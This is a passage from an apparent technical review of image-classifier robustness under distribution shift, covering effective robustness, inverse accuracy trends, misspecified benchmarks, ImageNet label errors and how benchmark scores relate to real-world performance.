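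Suppose the line for some shift has a slope of 1 and lies 0.5 below the original accuracy on the probit scale. A classifier with 70% ordinary accuracy should then get 51.0% under the shift, and one with 85% should get 70.4%. If both score as predicted, replacing the first with the second reduces the accuracy lost under the shift from 19.0 percentage points to 14.6, but effective robustness stays at zero. A third classifier with 70% ordinary accuracy and 60% under the shift has an effective robustness of 9 percentage points, although it makes more errors than the second on both tests.

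Real models can differ far more than this. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) compares how much of their ImageNet accuracy classifiers keep under several natural shifts. CLIP ViT-L/14 had an ImageNet accuracy of 75.5% and kept 93.8% of it, while ResNet-34 had 73.3% and kept only 42.3%. Because their ImageNet accuracies are so close, a line would predict almost the same shifted accuracy for both, so most of the difference is effective robustness.

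Effective robustness can also be calculated for the ImageNet-9 results. For the five ImageNet classifiers in Xiao and colleagues' main table, a linear fit predicting accuracy on random backgrounds from ImageNet accuracy has an R² of 0.88 on the probit scale. The fit predicts 72.6% for ResNet-50, which scored 76.3%, so its effective robustness is 3.7 points. EfficientNet-b0 has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but scored 4.1 points below the fit's prediction.

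For the five networks trained on ImageNet-9L, a line predicting accuracy on random backgrounds from accuracy on the original photographs fits even better, with an R² of 0.97. A high R² is easier to get here because each group has only five networks, one of them much weaker than the rest. Still, a general link would predict most of the improvement on random backgrounds in both groups, though not the difference between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0.

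### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

Miller and colleagues found shifts with no clear trend, but not a trend in which better models do worse. Such a trend is easy to imagine. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (first posted in 2022), give the example of two classes that each have their own background in the training data and exchange backgrounds in the shifted test. Relying on the background then raises one accuracy and lowers the other. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

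They looked for this pattern in real data, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used in training and froze everything except the last layer. They then retrained that layer 100 times for each network, once for each combination of ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. They also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty for responding to the same features, which forced the classifiers to do the task in different ways.

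In nearly all cases, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. This pattern was much clearer among the deliberately varied classifiers than among those with standard training, whose accuracies at the familiar hospitals covered only a narrow range. In some plots, both accuracies rose together at first, then accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising.

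Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they tested too narrow a range of models. To demonstrate this, they plotted their own results for all ten networks together, keeping only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of classifiers with almost the same ordinary accuracy but very different accuracies at the new hospital. A study that keeps only the version of each model with the best ordinary accuracy would have the same problem.

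Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between accuracy and robustness in four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, a set of composite images in which 95% of the training birds are on matching scenery. They trained classifiers based on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and recorded their accuracy after every pass through the data. Higher ordinary accuracy went with lower worst-group accuracy, whether they retrained the whole network or only the last layer. The worst group is usually one with mismatched scenery, so this is direct evidence that better classifiers can be easier to mislead with a background.

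But these classifiers all started from the same ResNet-50 and differed in training length, random seed and how the training balanced or mixed the examples. The result therefore shows that a classifier can gain ordinary accuracy by relying more on the background, but not that starting from a stronger ImageNet network makes a bird classifier easier to mislead.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data. With larger shifts, more of the clues that models have learned become misleading, and the trend can disappear or reverse. Under the most extreme shifts, such as training on infographics and testing on quick drawings, all models do poorly on the new data, regardless of their accuracy on the original data.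 They call this ordering informal and say they cannot estimate how common inverse relations are.

### Do the usual benchmarks test spurious correlations?

A rising line might also mean that the test was too easy for classifiers that rely on spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks meant to test robustness to these correlations do not include shifts that make them harmful. (*Domain generalization* is the study of how well models do on data from new sources.) If cows are on grass in both the training photographs and the shifted ones, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows will do well on both.

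Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark *misspecified*. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article about the work, says that models using every correlation in the training data still do well on the new data in such a benchmark. In a well-specified benchmark, the shift changes the spurious correlation enough that relying on it lowers accuracy. The researchers derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

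A simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained on only a causal feature with one trained on that feature plus several non-causal ones. The model with all the features predicts better when the link between the non-causal features and the outcome is the same in the test data as in training, but the model with only the causal feature predicts better when that link is reversed.

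Using the background can lower a model's accuracy even if the background matches the object in most photographs. In the two-signal model of ships and cows, Model A does better by ignoring the background once it conflicts with the object in more than about 22% of photographs. On a test with fewer conflicts, Model A would score higher by using the background, even if many of the scenes were unfamiliar.

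Many benchmarks test a different kind of change. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the new data contain features that were absent from the training data, from *correlation shift*, where the link between a feature and the label changes. Its example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label flips between training and test. A new artistic style is mostly a diversity shift, so a classifier that handles new styles well can still fail when a familiar feature appears with a different class.

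Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so they consider those benchmarks misspecified for this purpose. They recommend looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. They are most concerned about medicine. Stanford HAI describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated, and a test set with the same tubes would not reveal the problem.

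### Test images on which better models do worse

Even a benchmark with a strong upward trend may contain many images that follow the opposite trend. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such images with a method called OODSelect.

They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on a benchmark's training data and record which shifted test images each one gets right. They then choose a subset size and give each image a weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected images, with a penalty if the subset's size strays from the chosen one.

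With so many images, weaker models will do better than stronger ones on some by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues use one group of models to choose the images and another to calculate the correlation. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted test set | Inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
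| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (text) | Toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour or not | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour or not | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Ten animal classes | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

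For the chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the inverse subset. The remaining 23% of the images must therefore follow a very strong rising trend to make the overall correlation positive. In the other datasets in the table, the inverse subset is at most half of the test set, and in PACS it is very small. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their abstract before publication, from describing the rising trend as "often an artifact" of pooling different kinds of examples to saying that it "can be an artifact".

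The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets. It was near zero in subsets of the images that models most often got wrong, which the researchers take as evidence that OODSelect doesn't just pick out hard or mislabelled images. The inverse correlation also held, though more weakly, when they used some families of networks to choose the images and tested other families on them.

The comparison with the hardest images does not fully rule out labelling errors. In a two-class task, a better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Mislabelled images would therefore produce an inverse trend. This trend can't be detected using images that nearly every model gets wrong, because accuracy on them varies too little between models to show much correlation in either direction.

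OODSelect also doesn't identify the clue that misleads the better models. The dataset most relevant to backgrounds is Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues. On photographs from a new location, the overall correlation was 0.89, but OODSelect found 1,000 images with a correlation of −0.77. The images it selected include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those it left out include centred bobcats in daylight, much like the training photographs. Lighting and visibility may therefore matter as much as scenery.

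CLIP and similar vision-language models did not follow the inverse trend. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested them without further training, the correlations on the selected images were between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on either set of images. Either both sets were new to the models, or both may have been in their web training data.

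Part of the disagreement is about what counts as spurious. A correlation that helps on average in both old and new data is arguably not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues respond that a correlation can look harmless on average while causing errors for a particular group, such as patients with one kind of lung condition.

### Backgrounds that are random or always wrong

ImageNet-9 is a good test of the misspecification argument, because Mixed-Rand removes the link between background and class and Mixed-Next reverses it. Relying on the background lowers accuracy on both, as the gains from training on random backgrounds showed.

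Xiao and colleagues' trend lines rise for all the composite sets, so networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better even when the background is always wrong. The trend should have disappeared on these composites if it depended on an intact correlation between object and background. In Li's 2026 study, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the hardest pairing was 0.93. That pairing is a less complete reversal than Mixed-Next, because Li chose it for its difficulty and some of its backgrounds may not suggest any of the other seven objects. The sea behind a truck, for example, mainly suggests a ship.

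These results can fit with Teney and colleagues' inverse trends, depending on how the models in each comparison differ. In the two-signal model, a classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is *o* + *s* when the background matches and *o* − *s* when it is reversed, where *o* comes from the object and *s* from the background. Across a group of classifiers, the covariance between the two accuracies is the variance of *o* minus the variance of *s*. The accuracies therefore rise together if the classifiers vary more in *o* than in *s*, and move in opposite directions if they vary more in *s*.

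For example, if *o* and *s* vary independently and *o* has three times the standard deviation of *s*, the correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. If *o* is the same for every classifier, the correlation is −1. So the same reversed test can give a strong positive correlation in one group of classifiers and a perfect negative correlation in another.

Teney and colleagues' groups of classifiers are close to the second case. When they retrain only the last layer, every classifier has the same information about the object and differs mainly in how it weights that information. Xiao and colleagues compare networks ranging from a small one designed for phones to the much larger DPN-92, and these probably differ widely in how well they recognise objects. Salaudeen and colleagues' conditions concern whether relying on a spurious feature does harm, so they seem less useful for predicting the trend among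 networks that also differ in many other ways.

The trend is probably positive partly because backgrounds can add only a limited amount to a network's ImageNet accuracy. An AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone reached 14.4% on the 1,000 classes. Backgrounds contribute more than that figure suggests, because they can settle cases where the object is unclear, but a network that improves from 68% to 80% is still unlikely to get most of those 12 points from them. On the Waterbirds training images, by contrast, a classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time, so a bird classifier can get nearly all of its ordinary accuracy that way.

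The trends on ImageNet-9 are also averages over nine broad classes. If a better network gained 5 points on eight of the classes and lost 20 on the ninth, its average would still rise by 2.2 points. Similarly, on CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-L/14 lost less accuracy on average than the smaller model used to select the photographs, but more on garter snakes.

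## What does a higher benchmark score tell us about progress?

AlexNet gets 57% of ImageNet's validation photographs right, and the best classifiers now get about 91%. This rise could be evidence for three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of test:

- *The ranking carries over.* If one classifier beats another on ImageNet, it also beats it on other images. Testing this takes a range of models and at least one other dataset, preferably with different classes and sources.
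- *The level carries over.* A classifier that scores 85% on ImageNet gets about 85% right elsewhere. Testing this takes correctly labelled photographs from wherever people will use the classifier.
- *The cues have improved.* The classifier relies more on the object and is harder to mislead. Testing this takes experiments that change one cue and keep the others the same, such as composites with a control for pasting.

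Classifiers that recognise ships by the water around them could keep both their ranking and their accuracy on new images, as long as the ships in those images are also on water.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare benchmarks to psychological tests. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that broader conclusions need more assumptions. They review the evidence on ImageNet and conclude that it supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about how accurate they are. None of the five types of inference they describe concerns which cues a model uses to achieve its score.

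### Does the ranking carry over?

The best evidence that a higher benchmark score reflects progress comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), which introduces a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. It has 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet, each with 1,000 web images whose captions resemble the definition of the class. No human checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

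Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, and the designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, at roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but on both datasets the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet. The researchers fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget to avoid steering the results towards the order they expected.

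This result applies to network designs rather than already trained networks, because each network was trained on ImageNot before being tested on it. It is also little evidence about whether the networks rely on objects or backgrounds. ImageNot's pictures also come from the web, where objects presumably appear in their usual surroundings, so a design that is good at learning from backgrounds could do well on both datasets.

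The ranking is less reliable for specialised images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 ImageNet models on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers the models with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. A slope of 0.11 means that 10 more points on ImageNet went with 1.1 more points on the task.

| Task | Correlation | Slope |
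|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The satellite task left little room for improvement, since every model that scored above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% right. On the eye-disease task, which did have room, more varied augmentation of colour and geometry raised the score by about 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. Newer model designs barely helped.

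These results are compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary and shifted accuracy, because Miller and colleagues usually tested models on shifted images without further training, whereas Fang and colleagues retrained theirs for each task. The camera-trap task also did not test models on new scenery, since its training and test photographs came from the same locations.

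A newer study, Stevens's *BioBench* (2025), largely confirms that the link is weak. It tested 46 vision models on nine ecology tasks. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and ecology performance was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens estimates that when two models are both above 75%, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy does worse on ecology about 30% of the time. But the formula used for this estimate is exact only for Kendall's rank correlation, and Stevens used Spearman's. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the share is closer to 36%.

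Correlations tend to shrink when a comparison covers a narrower range of models, which may explain part of the fall from 0.55 to 0.42. The flat slopes that Fang and colleagues found are better evidence, because a narrower range does not by itself flatten a slope. ImageNet accuracy can still help in choosing an ecology model. When Stevens compared the best model from each of 11 families, SigLIP 2 came first on both ImageNet and the ecology tasks. But BioCLIP 2, which specialises in biology, scored 4.8 points higher than the general model AIMv2 on ecology, despite scoring 6.7 points lower on ImageNet.

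### Does the level carry over?

Accuracy often falls even when the new data are very similar to the original test data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2, a re-created test set, than on the original.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on photographs of household objects from around the world. Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with only 0.53 extra points on DollarStreet, a collection from 54 countries, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2. Average accuracy on DollarStreet rose by 18.9 points between the weakest and the best models. Between the same models, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled, because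 accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones.

The tripling may exaggerate the change, because weak models get so few DollarStreet photographs right that their regional gaps have to be small. If a model's accuracy rises from 10% to 30% in Europe and from 5% to 18% in Africa, the gap grows from 5 points to 12 but hardly changes on the probit scale (from 0.36 to 0.39). This is the reverse of the ceiling effect that shrinks background gaps among strong models. On GeoDE, a similar collection on which models are more accurate, the regional gap showed no clear trend, so progress on ImageNet had not narrowed the gap on either dataset.

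More representative training data helped more than a higher ImageNet score. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet, which cut its accuracy gap between regions from 17.1 to 5.5 points on that dataset. The gap also fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that, without such retraining, its models have slightly smaller accuracy gaps between income levels on DollarStreet than the original SigLIP models. In all these comparisons, the objects probably differ between homes as much as the rooms around them do, so the gaps do not measure how much the models rely on backgrounds.

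### Label errors near the top of the scale

Measured accuracy also depends on whether the labels are right. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that human annotators, on average, preferred the models' answers to the original ImageNet labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) warned that it had become hard to tell whether further gains were meaningful or came from fitting the benchmark's quirks.

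Volkov, Kisel and colleagues have since relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs with a team of trained annotators (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class.

Their figures suggest that the original test can measure little further improvement. Of the 48,114 photographs with at least one ImageNet object, 4,150 have a wrong original label. A classifier that always named an object in the picture could therefore match at most 91.4% of the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate model tested, matches 91.3%, even though it is wrong on 8.6% of the photographs by the new labels.

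EVA-02 can only score this high by repeating some of the labelling errors. It gives a correct answer on about 42,570 of the photographs with correct original labels but matches the original label on about 43,940, so it must have repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370 photographs, a third of those mislabelled. It presumably learned these mistakes from similar ones in the training data. A small gain at this level could come from better recognition or from better imitation of the errors.

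Making a test harder can increase its share of wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 validation photographs that 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers all got wrong. Where the new annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% of the photographs had a wrong label. Benchmark builders who keep only the images that models fail on will therefore collect many labelling errors. In the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the photographs have no correct label among the accepted answers.

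Errors in a benchmark's answers affect models' ranking less than their scores, but they can change conclusions about robustness. Correcting the answers in ImageNet-Hard raised the average effective robustness of 22 models trained on images and text from −3.7 to +2.1 points. Many of those corrections came from AI judges, and Guo found a smaller change on the half that people had relabelled, from −12.5 to −8.4.

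Label errors are probably a minor problem for CounterAnimal, the set of photographs of animals in usual and unusual places. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 293 of its 13,334 photographs, or about 2%, have a wrong label, while most models' accuracy is about 10 points or more lower on the hard group than on the easy group.

### What a benchmark rewards

Developers tend to keep the changes that raise a benchmark score, regardless of where the improvement comes from. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that dropout and batch normalization, two standard training techniques, caught on because they improved results on ImageNet.

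In the two-signal model of ships and cows, swapping the strengths of the object evidence (*f*) and the background evidence (*b*) leaves accuracy unchanged when the background matches the object. Model A, with *f* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and a second model, with *f* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, both get 86.8% of these photographs right. When the background conflicts with the object, Model A gets 74.9% right and the second model gets 25.1%.

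A test with some conflicting backgrounds would distinguish the two, but it might still reward the wrong kind of progress. Model C improves on Model A only by using the scenery more, yet its average score is higher than Model A's unless more than about 18% of the test photographs have conflicting backgrounds. Such photographs appear to be much rarer in ImageNet, since the original background caused errors in only about 3% of photographs in Xiao and colleagues' test.

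Selecting classifiers by average accuracy does not penalise them for using backgrounds when doing so raises their test scores. If more accurate classifiers are harder to mislead with changed backgrounds, that is a by-product of better object recognition. Replacing ImageNet with another collection of ordinary web photographs would probably not change the incentive to use backgrounds, since Salaudeen and Hardt found that the same designs do best on such a collection.

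Robustness gained as a by-product may not appear in every new model. Volkov and colleagues cropped the validation photographs tightly around each labelled object. EVA-02 lost 33.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with whole photographs, while the largest SigLIP 2 model, which is slightly less accurate on whole photographs, lost 17.6. Many of the crops show tiny objects, which are rarely enlarged in ImageNet training images, so the missing background may not be the only cause of the losses. With looser crops that still contained a single labelled object, EVA-02 lost 13.6 points and SigLIP 2 lost 10.1. Even so, EVA-02 had the highest ImageNet accuracy and was not the model least dependent on the surroundings.

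### Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy

One remedy is to report more than accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measures nine qualities of 326 models, including how much accuracy they lose when the background comes from another class. It also combines the nine into a single score, with weights that users can adjust. Even when only backgrounds matter, the separate numbers can lead to different choices of model.

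Suppose a buyer is choosing between two hypothetical models, P and Q. The six rows after ImageNet accuracy use test sets like those of ImageNet-9, and the last two use pairings like Li's, where each kind of object has its own kind of background. All figures are percentages except the two gaps.

| Measurement | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85 | 85 |
| Background-only accuracy | 24 | 16 |
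| Accuracy, background from the object's own class | 94 | 82 |
| Accuracy, background from a random class | 88 | 74 |
| Background gap in points | 6 | 8 |
| Background gap on the probit scale | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy on the worst class (fish), random backgrounds | 52 | 66 |
| Accuracy, average of random pairings | 56 | 54 |
| Accuracy, fixed hard pairing | 46 | 51 |

Background-only accuracy is a reason to choose P if the buyer's photographs often show objects that are distant or half hidden by fog, in normal scenery. If the scenery is misleading, this accuracy isn't enough on its own to rule P out.

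**The gap in points** is also smaller for P. On random backgrounds, P makes 12 errors per 100 photographs and Q makes 26, so P is the better choice for a varied mix of scenes. The difference between the gaps is less certain than the difference in errors. With 4,050 test images, as in ImageNet-9, the standard error of the difference between the gaps could be as large as 1.1 points, so a 2-point difference might be due to chance.

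Q's smaller probit gap makes it interesting mainly for research. P's error rate doubles when the backgrounds become random, while Q's rises by less than half, so Q's training may have changed how it uses backgrounds. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should check how well Q classifies pasted objects, since it gets 18% wrong even when the background fits. For practical use, the smaller gap does not make up for Q's extra errors.

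Judged by accuracy on the worst class, Q is the better choice for anyone who needs to recognise fish. P's average hides its weakness on fish because P gets 92.5% right on the other eight classes. The lowest of nine scores is often low partly by chance, so the buyer should confirm the result on new photographs of fish.

P leads Q by 2 points on random pairings but trails by 5 on the fixed hard pairing. The hard pairing favours Q if the buyer expects similar combinations of object and background and neither model was used to choose the pairing. Such a reversal would be unusual, since Li found none among real classifiers that met the study's criterion.

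The buyer would also need the results for each object. In the half of Li's classifiers used to choose the pairing, putting a building behind an airplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a plain grey background, while putting one behind a train raised it by 1 point. If P loses its lead only because of airplanes in front of buildings, someone who sorts photographs of horses can ignore the hard pairing and choose P.
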